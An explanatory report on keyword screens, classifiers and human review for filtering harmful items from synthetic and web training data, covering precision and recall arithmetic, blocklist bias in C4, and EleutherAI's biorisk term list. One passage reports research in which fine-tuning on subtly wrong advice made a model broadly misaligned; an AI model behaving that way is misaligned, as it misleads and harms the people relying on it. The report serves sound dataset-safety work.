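# Keyword screens with human review in synthetic training data: what they catch, what they cost and what they miss

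## What is a keyword screen with human review, and where does it sit in making synthetic data?

Synthetic training data are examples that a language model writes for training, usually pairs of a prompt (a user's question or request) and a response. Developers use them because human-written examples are expensive and slow to collect. But a model that writes millions of questions and answers will occasionally produce one that developers don't want in a training set, such as a request for help with a nerve agent or an answer that provides it. A keyword screen is the simplest safeguard. It flags any text that contains at least one string from a fixed list, and each flagged text is called a match. In human review, a person reads the matches and decides which to keep. Developers often also run the same texts through a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely each text is to be harmful.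 Much of the design concerns what to do when the list and the classifier disagree.

### From topic to training example

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) generated data in an order that later pipelines still broadly follow. The researchers started a pool with 175 seed tasks they wrote by hand. At each step, their program drew eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two model-written, and asked the language model GPT-3 for similar new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for the new instructions. A filter removed near-duplicates and unusable items, and the rest joined the pool for the next round. The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances, which the researchers used to fine-tune (further train) GPT-3 itself.

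That gives five stages: a topic or seed, a prompt, a response, filtering, and training. Builders vary the first stage most. *Neurograf v1* (2026), on a family of Romanian language models, describes taking topics from the web addresses of Romanian pages. A small model makes a rough yes-or-no selection before any prompt exists, and the builders accept some errors for speed. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) starts from invented users and scenarios, generates 53,333 dialogues from their combinations, grades them, and keeps 46,623. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, use no seeds. They give a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model writes a question, and a second pass produces the answer.

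### Before the response or after it

A screen can run after the prompt is written but before the response is generated, or it can run on the finished pair. NVIDIA's Nemotron models have had checks at both stages, though these use classifiers instead of keyword lists. In the pipeline of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), each prompt's safety category and the output of several small classifiers determine which policy a model follows when it writes the response. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a content-safety classifier that filters finished responses.

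Screening prompts before generating responses is more efficient than screening finished pairs. For a set of three million pairs, Xu and colleagues needed 1.55 hours to generate the prompts and 50 hours to generate the responses. For a set of one million from a larger model, they needed 3.5 hours for the prompts and 150 for the responses. Responses therefore took about 97% of the generating time, but a screen that removes 8% of the prompts saves only about 8% of the response time. The larger gain is probably in reviewers' time, because they read a short question instead of a question and its long answer. One decision can also cover several responses (for one kind of training set, Xu and colleagues sampled five per prompt). Removing a hazardous prompt at this stage also prevents the model from generating a hazardous answer to it.

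A screen that checks only prompts will miss harmful responses to harmless prompts, however good its keyword list. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a deliberate case. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user queries in each of eight domains, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, and then write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each query. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved badly even on questions far from the subject of the advice. The good and bad versions of the data contained the same queries, so no check on prompts could have told the versions apart.

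It is less clear how often this happens unintentionally. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, sent 1,250 prompts to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off, and had annotators label each prompt and each response separately. Of the responses, 141 were harmful to some degree, and 32 of those answered prompts labelled "safe". A rule that checks a response only when its prompt is harmful would have caught the other 109, or 77%. Of the 32 it would have missed, 29 had the lowest harmful grade and none had the highest. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every grade of severity, so the study shows that such a rule can miss harmful responses, but the 77% is a poor guide to how many it would catch in a synthetic training set.

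A harmful prompt can also be paired with a harmless response. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 resulting prompt-response pairs contained a response that complied with a malicious request, as judged by a language model. Developers often want harmful prompts with good refusals in their data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a dataset of harmful requests and polite refusals, and a screen that deleted every alarming prompt would have deleted most of it.

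### Strings and scores

String matching takes few steps. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes them for a guardrail that screens users' prompts, not training data. The software reduces each word to its dictionary form, compares the result with a fixed blocklist, and rejects the whole prompt if anything matches. A program that looks for "graph" anywhere in a text will also match "paragraph" and "photograph", while one that looks for the whole word will miss "graphs" unless it first strips the ending. Because both programs compare only characters, a list that includes "anthrax" flags a school question about Pasteur's vaccine as well as a request to culture the bacterium. String matching needs very little computation. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of finding text about chemical,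 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in web data, and string matching needed the least computation.

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and Anthropic compares its own classifier for nuclear-weapons questions to an email spam filter. A classifier reads the whole text and returns a score, and the developer picks a threshold that turns the score into a decision. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also more harmless ones. Maini and colleagues have two models score web text from 0 to 5 and keep the higher score, because they would rather flag too much than miss something. They chose classifiers because they think profanity checkers and web-address filters cannot capture subtler forms of harm. That is a fair complaint about word lists, but a classifier depends on the examples used to develop it. Chen and colleagues ranked their classifiers on documents that a model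 had written for the test. When they added the top scorer to their main filter as a second step on real web text, the combination did not reduce the trained model's knowledge of weapons. They suspect that the test documents were too unlike the real ones.

### Four things to do with a match

The bluntest option is to delete any item that contains a listed word. *SeRL* (2025) describes a filter that removes model-written instructions containing words such as "image", "map", "plot" or "write a program", and Wang and colleagues used a similar list. Both lists serve quality rather than safety, since a text-only model cannot draw a map, for example. A safety filter of this kind works the same way and has the same drawback of removing usable items. A rule against "plot" would also delete a request to summarise the plot of a novel.

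In a cascade, the match goes to a classifier, which may clear it. The clearest example, again on web text, is *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models. The group checked more than 400 million documents against a list of about 6,000 terms typical of writing on biological risk. About 90% passed this check. The rest, which contained two or more of the terms, went to a classifier for the final decision. This saved compute because the classifier takes more to run than the keyword check.

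In unconditional review (this report's label, since the practice has no settled name), a person reads every keyword match, whatever score the classifier gave it. The classifier can flag more items but cannot clear a match. The argument for this rule is that the keyword screen and the classifier fail on different items. One argument against it is that reviewers also make mistakes. *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well people and models write prompts for image generators, used a related procedure on a small scale. A language model checked 7,200 prompts before any image generation and flagged two, which people then judged safe. Two prompts are easy to review, but a broad word list produces thousands of matches, and at that volume it matters a good deal who reads them.

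A developer can also leave the data unchanged and use matches only to choose items for an audit, in which someone reads a sample to learn what kinds of hazard the pipeline produces. Chen and colleagues checked that their filter was finding the right material by reading samples of the documents it had flagged. Maini and colleagues propose that every released dataset come with a "data safety report card" giving the frequency of harmful text by category. Both projects used a classifier to flag text, but a word list can pick items for the same purposes. An audit can improve the next version of a dataset, but any harmful match outside the sample stays in the current version.

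### An invented set of 100,000 prompts

Which of the four makes sense depends on how many matches there are and how many of them are harmful. The examples from here on use an invented set of 100,000 prompts, 500 of them harmful, and the same invented error rates, given below.

Prevalence is the share of harmful prompts in the set, here 0.5%, or 500 of 100,000. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that a screen flags. The keyword screen has a recall of 90%, so it flags 450 harmful prompts and misses 50. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a screen flags. The keyword screen's rate is 8%, so it flags 7,960 of the 99,500 harmless prompts, bringing the total flagged to 8,410. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here 450 of 8,410, or 5.4%. A reviewer would read nearly 18 harmless prompts for each harmful one. The classifier, with a recall of 85%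 and a false positive rate of 1%, flags fewer prompts but misses more of the harmful ones.

| | Keyword screen | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 450 | 425 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 7,960 | 995 |
| All prompts flagged | 8,410 | 1,420 |
| Precision | 5.4% | 29.9% |
| Harmful prompts missed | 50 | 75 |

A precision of 5.4% looks like the mark of a bad list, but the list is doing a fair amount of work. Before screening there are 199 harmless prompts for every harmful one, and among the matches there are fewer than 18. The list has improved the odds by a factor of 11.25, which is simply the recall divided by the false positive rate. The trouble is where the odds started. In general:

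precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Keep the list exactly as it is and change only the set, and precision moves a long way:

| Prevalence | Harmful prompts flagged | All prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 | 8,410 | 5.4% |
| 1% | 900 | 8,820 | 10.2% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 16,200 | 55.6% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 49,000 | 91.8% |

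If prevalence stays at 0.5%, perfect recall raises precision only to 5.9%, while halving the false positive rate from 8% to 4% raises it to 10.2%. For half the matches to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45%, which is hard to achieve with a list broad enough to catch nine in ten harmful prompts.

A prevalence of half a percent seems to be of the right order for general-purpose data. Xu and colleagues ran the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 over their datasets and found that less than 1% of the items might contain a harmful instruction or response, though that count includes the classifier's errors. Prevalence can be much higher in data about hazardous subjects. The dialogue pipeline in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* aims for harmful content in half its dialogues because they are meant for training classifiers. Precision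 measured on a half-harmful set is a poor guide to precision on ordinary synthetic prompts.

Low precision can also come from a screen that targets the wrong thing, as in the measurements of Mishra and colleagues. Of their test pairs, 3.56% were harmful. Two off-the-shelf safety models that read only the prompt reached recalls of 0.73 and 0.84 on these pairs, with precisions of 0.05 and 0.06. Those precisions are close to the invented screen's 5.4%, even though prevalence was seven times as high. The safety models flagged prompts that looked malicious, but the label recorded whether the response was harmful, and the seven chat models mostly declined to act on those prompts. A developer who knows only that precision is 5% cannot tell whether the target is rare or the screen is aimed at the wrong thing. The false positive rate separates the two cases. It is 8% for the invented screen, while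 the published figures imply about 49% for the safety models.

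## How have dataset builders used keyword lists, and what did they do with the matches?

Most dataset builders who have publicly described their keyword lists deleted everything the lists matched, and few mention reading any of the matches first. The best evidence on the effects of deleting matches comes from a collection of web pages, because outside researchers later examined what its word list had removed.

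### C4 and the bad-word list

Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a set of English web pages, to train a language model called T5. They took the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and applied a series of cleaning rules. One rule dropped any page that contained even one entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's original compilers wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a false match removes one suggestion rather than a whole page.

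*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built with the same filters except the word list. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but 21% of the words, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that remained. Removing any page that contains a listed word tends to remove long pages, since they have more chances to contain one. On synthetic data, the same list should flag long responses far more often than short questions.

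Dodge and colleagues had software sort a random 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary to see what they were about. Sixteen groups, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, while others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Most of what the list removed was therefore apparently about something other than sex. The 31% is only a rough guide to the list's precision, because nobody judged the pages one by one and a hateful page can easily land in a group about politics.

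Of the identity terms the researchers checked, words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were not offensive or not sexual. Several of these pages were about same-sex marriage or relationships.

The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. These rates depend on a statistical model that estimates a page's dialect from its words. The model was trained on tweets and census data, so its labels for web pages are probably rough, but that is unlikely to explain all of a nearly sevenfold gap. Part of the cause is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers use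 among themselves without offence. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web data.

### What later audits add

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on samples from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They identified the people named in the pages, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. The table gives the results for the C4 list; HateBase, a list of racist and misogynist terms; and a small classifier trained to detect toxic text.

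| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

All three filters removed more mentions of women than of men from the same background. Part of that gap comes from the filters working as intended, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed. But the five HateBase entries that matched most often included "married to" and "of white", which are harder to defend. Anyone who had read fifty matches would probably have removed "married to" from the list.

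In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students judge 500 web sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what four filters, including the C4 list, had flagged. This does not mean that keyword lists have a precision of 11.5%, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and two of the four filters were classifiers.

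The same audit found that the C4 list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Both figures cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't show how much writing about transgender people the list would remove from the web as a whole.

A list also finds only the kinds of harm its compilers had in mind. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guard models (language models trained to label text safe or unsafe) on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each model labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. Most of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property and privacy, but 6.7% were for weapons. The 500 sentences that the students judged included some that only the guard models had flagged. Across all 500, the students would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models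 flagged, so the flags are a poor count of real harm. They still show why a developer worried about nerve agents can't rely on a list of sexual words and slurs.

### What unread deletion would do to synthetic prompts

If a developer deletes every match in the invented set of 100,000 prompts, 91,590 remain, 50 of them harmful. Prevalence falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%, but 8% of the harmless prompts are lost. The loss can be much higher in some subjects, even if many developers would accept the 8% average. Suppose that 2,000 of the harmless prompts are about microbiology, and that a list full of pathogen names matches 60% of them. Deletion then removes 1,200 of the 2,000, while the false positive rate on all other subjects is 6.9%. The model learns much less microbiology, although the totals are unchanged.

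Developers of synthetic data can cheaply generate new prompts to replace the ones they lose, which they can't do with web pages written by particular people. But the new prompts go through the same list, so the gap in microbiology stays unless someone notices it. The dialect figures from C4 probably apply less well to synthetic data, because models mostly write standard English unless a developer asks for something else.

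A high match rate can also be hard to interpret if nobody reads the matches. To train a model for Traditional Chinese, *Bailong* (2024) deleted every text that contained a banned word for sex, violence or profanity. Most of its sources lost little, but one collection of Chinese web text lost about 90%, which the paper attributes to sexual content. That may well be right, since web crawls can contain a lot of pornographic spam, but one badly chosen keyword could produce a similar figure. A person could tell which it was by reading a few dozen matches.

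### Lists used alongside classifiers

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains an early account of a large laboratory using a word list together with classifiers. OpenAI used the list and its own classifiers to identify documents likely to contain erotic text, then removed them from the training data. It did not publish the list or the number of documents, or explain how it combined the two signals. EleutherAI documented its cascade for text on biological risk much more fully.

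Adding a classifier helps only if it can distinguish harmless uses of a listed word from harmful ones. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between the three guard models and the C4 list, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two models scored about 0.5 and Llama Guard scored 0.25. Some of that agreement must be justified, because the list does find sexual text. But if a guard model flags text because of the same words as the list, it will clear fewer of the list's false matches than a developer might hope.

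Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering over time. Google's Gemma team, for example, mentioned "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without giving the rules. The survey lists ten models whose developers mention no filtering of harmful text at all. (It counts GPT-4 among them, apparently overlooking the passage on erotic text.)

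*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that automated filtering removed or redacted sexual content and unneeded personal data from the model's training text. It doesn't specify whether the filter used word lists, classifiers or both, or how much it removed. Beam's builders plan to add detection for individual harms.

### Illegal images

No dataset builder may keep child sexual abuse images, and software can recognise known examples by hash matching. It computes a short fingerprint of each file and compares it with the fingerprints of images that experts have already identified. Like a word list, hash matching takes little compute and finds only what somebody has already listed.

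*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a different method for filtering a public set of 5.85 billion links to web images with their captions. The team filtered out illegal content using CLIP, a model that converts images and text into numbers so that similar content gets similar numbers. They warned that harmful images were likely to get past automated filters. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset and later released a version without the links it knew of.

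Schuhmann and colleagues kept all images that were offensive but legal. They attached classifier scores to each item, which marked about 3% of the images as unsafe for work, and let users decide what to exclude. This preserves the data for researchers who want to study it, but it also leaves users to check the flags, and they may instead delete everything above some score.

OpenAI reports using hash matching and a classifier on files that people upload to its products. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) is less specific about training data, saying that the company detects and removes abuse material and reports "confirmed" cases to the authorities. "Confirmed" suggests that somebody checks at least some of what the software finds, but OpenAI does not describe the procedure.

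### Rules for generated text

*Self-Instruct* used a word list to remove tasks unsuited to a text-only model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) later sorted prompts into topics for a similar purpose in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It removed or reduced topics that didn't suit its model, including requests for images and an excess of simple greetings.

One training set's builders used simple rules to catch traces of the models that had written their data. The set has about 2.3 million examples, many with step-by-step reasoning from models such as DeepSeek R1. A model trained on another model's text may start to call itself by that model's name. The builders' scripts, which are public, removed examples that mentioned other developers or a date cutoff (the point at which a model's knowledge ends), and examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected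 Chinese political values.

Before training the larger of two models, Ettinger and colleagues removed irrelevant prompts, as well as responses in which a model claimed to be something other than OLMo. The larger model's dataset has 14,552 fewer examples than the smaller model's, a difference of 0.6%. If these two filters account for the whole difference, nearly half of the removed examples came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

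To check whether filtering helped, the builders wrote an informal set of test questions and looked at how the trained model behaved. Such a test can show that a model still calls itself by the wrong name, but not which good examples the filter removed. The builders do not mention reading the examples that these rules matched.

At a later stage, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They filtered only the better answers at this stage, reasoning that a flawed answer might still be useful as the worse one in a pair.

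NVIDIA's team found in internal audits of its synthetic data that some models occasionally wrote as if they belonged to a particular country or party. The team searched for such language using keywords and regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many variants of a phrase. *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives patterns such as "our nation/party" followed by other words, and "our values". The team removed every example in which the reasoning or the response matched.

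These patterns make sense for text in which a model speaks for a government. They could also remove a company's mission statement or, depending on the full pattern, a restaurant booking for "our party of six". The team trained on more than 18 million samples but does not report how many it removed this way or mention anyone reading the removed samples. Without a count or a sample of the removed text, we cannot estimate the filter's precision.

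String rules work better when the string is itself what the developer wants to avoid. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes such a case in records of AI agents fixing software problems. NVIDIA's team excluded any record in which the agent used certain commands, such as "push" or "clone", in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Running one of these commands is the behavior the rule is meant to exclude, whereas a person who types "anthrax" may only be asking about a vaccine. The team also checked the agent's final changes for leftover debugging code, including "print(", but this rule was less precise because a correct program may need to print something.

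These word rules deal with political slant, mistaken identity and bad working habits. None of them targets hazardous requests. For those, NVIDIA's published accounts mostly describe using classifiers and other models. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), for example, describes prompting the model that wrote its chat responses to keep them safe, then filtering out unsafe ones with guard models.

### Has anyone sent every match to a person?

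None of the builders above describes having a person review every keyword match on a synthetic prompt regardless of its classifier score, though several have had people look at some of what an automatic filter selected. Some laboratories may review every match without publishing it, since they disclose little about filtering in general.

Ettinger and colleagues used something close to a keyword screen with human review to remove training examples that overlapped with their test questions. Their software split each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and dropped any training example that contained at least half of a question's runs. Some matches came only from stock phrases, so the builders inspected text from each test by hand to decide which phrases the software should ignore. The software then deleted the remaining matches without anyone reviewing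 them individually.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* filtered its translated safety data and had people check the filter. Software translated each example back into English, compared the result with the original, and removed examples with a similarity score below 0.8, which were 10–15% of the examples in each language. People then looked at the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to confirm that the filter was removing real failures. That is a sensible check for gross errors, but the doubtful cases are more likely to have scores near 0.8, which the reviewers did not examine.

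In *AtelierEval*, people judged every flagged prompt, but there were only two, and a language model had flagged them. Stranisci and Hardmeier also list a few projects as "human-in-the-loop" and describe two of them. In one, people chose which websites to include, and in the other, they wrote and labelled conversations. Neither description mentions people reading keyword matches.

When OpenAI monitors its products for child abuse material, human experts review content only if a classifier flags it. A text that the classifier wrongly scores as safe never reaches them through this route, even if it contains a word that would have alarmed them.

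## How is a term list built, and what recall and precision does it reach?

The keyword screen in the invented example has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 8%. A real screen's rates depend on the terms on its list and on what counts as a match. EleutherAI has published the fullest account of both, with test results, for its list of terms on biological risk. The list's measured recall is 98%, but the test was almost certain to produce a high figure.

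### Where the terms come from

The simplest method is to write the list by hand. The compiler starts from a policy that names the forbidden subjects, or asks experts, and writes down the names, abbreviations and synonyms that a text on each subject is likely to contain. This needs no labelled examples, and the list can cover a hazard that nobody has yet seen in the data. But the compiler has to think of every term, usually without knowing how often each one appears in harmless text. Chen and colleagues compiled a list of named entities connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They designed it to catch only some kinds of harm, so they left it out when they scored their other detection methods on test documents, and its recall is unknown.

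A builder who already has labelled harmful texts can count words instead, and look for those that are much more common in harmful texts than in harmless ones. Muhaimin and Mastorakis (2025), in *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves*, started from 14,500 harmful prompts. They removed very common words such as "the", then others such as "house" and "dog" that they often saw in safe prompts. They scored the remaining words by TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a factor that shrinks as more texts contain the word. Finally, they kept the words with the highest mutual information, which measures how much it helps, in guessing whether a prompt is harmful, to know whether the word is in it:

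mutual information = Σ p(w, h) × log₂ [ p(w, h) / (p(w) × p(h)) ]

Here w indicates whether the word is present, h indicates whether the prompt is harmful, and the sum runs over the four combinations of w and h. The method produced a list of 550 words, including "bomb", "suicide" and "revenge".

Mutual information favours common words, which is a drawback in a screen for rare and severe hazards. Suppose a builder has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. "Bomb" occurs in 100 of the harmful prompts and 5 of the harmless ones, while the name of a toxin occurs in 2 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. The toxin's name is the surer sign of harm in this set, but its mutual information is only 0.001 bits, against 0.040 for "bomb". A builder who keeps only the top few hundred words would probably lose the toxin's name, and would do well to add such names back by hand.

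Muhaimin and Mastorakis report that their system detected 98.71% of malicious prompts. The system combined a word list with a classifier and patterns for encoded text, so this figure doesn't measure the recall of the word list alone.

EleutherAI used a language model to find its terms. It started from research papers that come with WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Experts had marked some of the papers as containing "proxy" knowledge, which is harmless in itself but close to what someone would need for a biological weapon. The team then built the list in three steps:

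1. The model Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 of these target papers and extracted specialised terms from each, with instructions to prefer words that are rare or absent outside scientific writing.
2. The same model looked at each term on its own and judged whether it was relevant to biological risk.
3. The team compared how often each term occurred in target papers and in papers on general biology, and kept it only if target papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences.

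The final list has 6,178 terms. The team chose the 40% cut-off by trying several values on a separate set of labelled documents. The cut-off is fairly loose, since a term can pass even if 60% of its occurrences are in harmless papers. It still removes a lot of ordinary vocabulary, because the labelled collection held almost four other papers for every target paper. A term at the cut-off therefore occurs roughly two and a half times as often per target paper as per other paper.

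A model can read thousands of papers this way, which no expert would do, but it follows instructions imperfectly. The first prompt included an instruction to skip words that the pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus", yet the final list contains the plural "coronaviruses". The list has names of viruses and laboratory products, but also broad terms such as "bioinformatics", which are weak evidence that a text is dangerous.

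### What counts as a match

The same list can give very different results under different matching rules. For example, a search for "ricin" anywhere in a text also flags any text containing "pricing". Matching whole words avoids this but loses some recall, because it misses terms inside longer compounds. The choice matters most for short terms and abbreviations, which turn up inside other words by chance.

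A term list loses recall when it omits spelling variants. A list with "haemorrhagic" will miss "hemorrhagic", and one with a hyphenated strain name will miss the same name written with a space. Builders can list each variant or have the program standardise the text first by converting capitals to lower case, removing hyphens and reducing words to a base form. Adding variants of an unambiguous term lowers precision only slightly. Crudely trimming word endings is riskier because it can reduce "organization" to "organ".

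A term list can also include patterns that catch text encoded to hide its meaning. Muhaimin and Mastorakis look for hexadecimal code by matching runs of at least eight characters that are all digits or the letters A to F. This pattern also matches dates written like 20261007.

The number of matches a text needs to be flagged is probably the most important setting. Muhaimin and Mastorakis flag a prompt for further analysis if it contains a single listed word, while EleutherAI required two or more terms. To illustrate the difference, suppose matches fall at random and texts of a certain kind average m matches each. Such a text has no matches with probability e^(−m) and exactly one with probability m × e^(−m). The values of m below are invented.

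| Kind of text | Average matches | Flagged if one match is enough | Flagged if two are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Short harmful question | 1 | 63.2% | 26.4% |
| Long harmful article | 5 | 99.3% | 96.0% |

Requiring two matches removes most of the false alarms and lowers recall only slightly on long articles, but it loses more than half of the harmful questions that a single match would have caught. The reduction in false alarms is probably smaller in real text than in the table, because terms on the same subject tend to occur together, and a harmless microbiology paper will often contain a dozen. Still, EleutherAI's rule suits the web pages and papers it was filtering better than it would suit synthetic prompts, since a request to culture a named bacterium may contain only one listed term and so pass the screen.

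A builder can also divide the number of matches by the length of the text, as Chen and colleagues did. This corrects for the bias against long pages seen in C4, but it can give a long document a low score even when one passage is dangerous. A 10,000-word chapter with eight matches in one passage has 0.8 matches per 1,000 words, so it ranks below a 250-word news item with one match, which has 4. Dividing by length makes little sense for short prompts, because one match in a 12-word question comes to 83 per 1,000 words, and almost any prompt with a match would go to the top of the ranking.

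Chen and colleagues also combined the list with a classifier, so that either could flag a document. This did not consistently improve the trade-off between removing knowledge of weapons and keeping useful knowledge, perhaps because the classifier already caught much of the text containing the listed names. They measured the trade-off by testing models trained on the filtered text, and removing a few more documents would hardly change the test scores, however dangerous those documents were.

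### Testing the list on labelled documents

EleutherAI tested its list on two sets of labelled documents. The first contains research papers and versions of them that a language model rewrote as articles, lectures and exams. The second adds web documents. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| | Papers and rewrites | Web documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
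| Other documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Recall | 98.02% | 98.21% |
| Precision | 58.28% | 44.02% |
| Target documents missed | about 194 | about 194 |
| Other documents flagged | about 6,860 | about 13,500 |
| False positive rate | about 53% | about 69% |

The target papers in the test that produced the 98% recall come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms, so they share a vocabulary. Three-quarters of the target documents in the first set are rewrites, and the instructions for the articles and lectures told the model to keep all technical terminology. The 98% therefore mostly measures how often another paper from this collection, or a close copy of one, contains at least two of 6,178 terms typical of the collection, so a high figure is unsurprising. EleutherAI calls the recall near-perfect and concludes that the list is probably catching the vast majority of target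 documents, but the test supports a much narrower claim.

EleutherAI probably avoided a more basic mistake by keeping the test papers apart from the papers it mined for terms. The main text says the terms came from all 24,453 papers in the collection, which would include the test papers, but the appendix says they came from the 15,231 set aside for training. The appendix is more likely to be right because it describes the procedure in more detail.

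Adding web documents did not make the test harder, even though they are much more varied than research papers, because the team took them from about 75,000 documents that the list had already flagged. Llama 3.3 70B then labeled them. The test therefore could not include any web page on biological risk that the list had missed. The second set has 1,027 more target documents and 6,637 more other documents than the first, and the list flagged practically all of these additions. The number of misses stayed at about 194, so recall rose slightly only because the added target documents were certain to be flagged.

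Recall could be much lower on synthetic prompts, because someone who asks a chatbot a question in everyday words may use none of the specialised vocabulary that the extraction prompt was written to find. To learn how often that happens, a developer would have to label a sample of prompts that the list did not flag.

### Why a false positive rate of 69% fits with 8.42% flagged

In the second test, the list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents. In the pretraining data, it flagged only 8.42% of all documents. These figures are compatible because the two sets contain different kinds of harmless documents. Those in the test were largely biology papers and their rewrites, and a third were web documents included only because the list had flagged them. Most documents in the pretraining data are not about biology and contain none of the terms. Even if every flagged document there is harmless,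 the false positive rate can't be much higher than 8.4%.

EleutherAI did not measure precision on the pretraining data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. However, Llama labelled roughly 75,000 flagged web documents and placed 8,538 of them in the target class. If those documents are typical, precision on web text is roughly 11%. The true figure may be lower, because Llama was instructed to count borderline texts as targets. The estimate is much closer to the invented screen's 5.4% than to the 44% and 58% from the tests, in which more than a third of all documents were targets.

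### The classifier and the two filters

To reduce false alarms, EleutherAI trained a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents using ModernBERT, a small language model. The classifier scored each section of a flagged document from 0 to 1 for signs of the target subject. EleutherAI removed the document if any section scored above 0.0105, a very strict threshold.

The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on differently filtered data. The main training phase used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the final phase used 50 billion tokens with more scientific text. In both phases, the strong filter deleted everything the term list flagged. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept flagged text that the classifier cleared. The two filters therefore treated ten-elevenths of the training text identically.

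| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main phase | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, final phase | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Target knowledge, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Target knowledge, choices hidden | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General knowledge, average | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

Random guessing would score 25% on both tests of target knowledge. The multiple-choice row leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. This exclusion was needed because picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark. In the other test, the program never shows the model the choices together. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer and takes the most probable one.

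Both filters lowered the model's score to about chance when it could not compare the answer choices, and roughly halved its advantage over guessing when it could. The strong filter lowered general-knowledge scores by half a point on average, and the weak filter did not lower them. EleutherAI took this as a sign that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That conclusion depends on the tests, because an average over broad benchmarks would barely change if the model lost knowledge only in microbiology, the subject where such a list deletes the most.

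These results are better evidence of recall than the labelled test sets, because a list that missed much of the relevant web text would have left the model with more of the knowledge. But the benchmark's questions, like the test sets, come from the same collection of papers as the terms, so the list could have missed knowledge outside that collection without affecting the scores.

In the final phase, the classifier cleared a little under half of the list's matches. When EleutherAI used it in both phases, the two target scores averaged 30.50%, against 29.90% with the list alone, a difference small enough to be chance. With the threshold raised to 0.5, the classifier removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about one in nine of the list's matches. That agrees with the estimate of 11% precision, although the classifier was trained partly on the same Llama labels.

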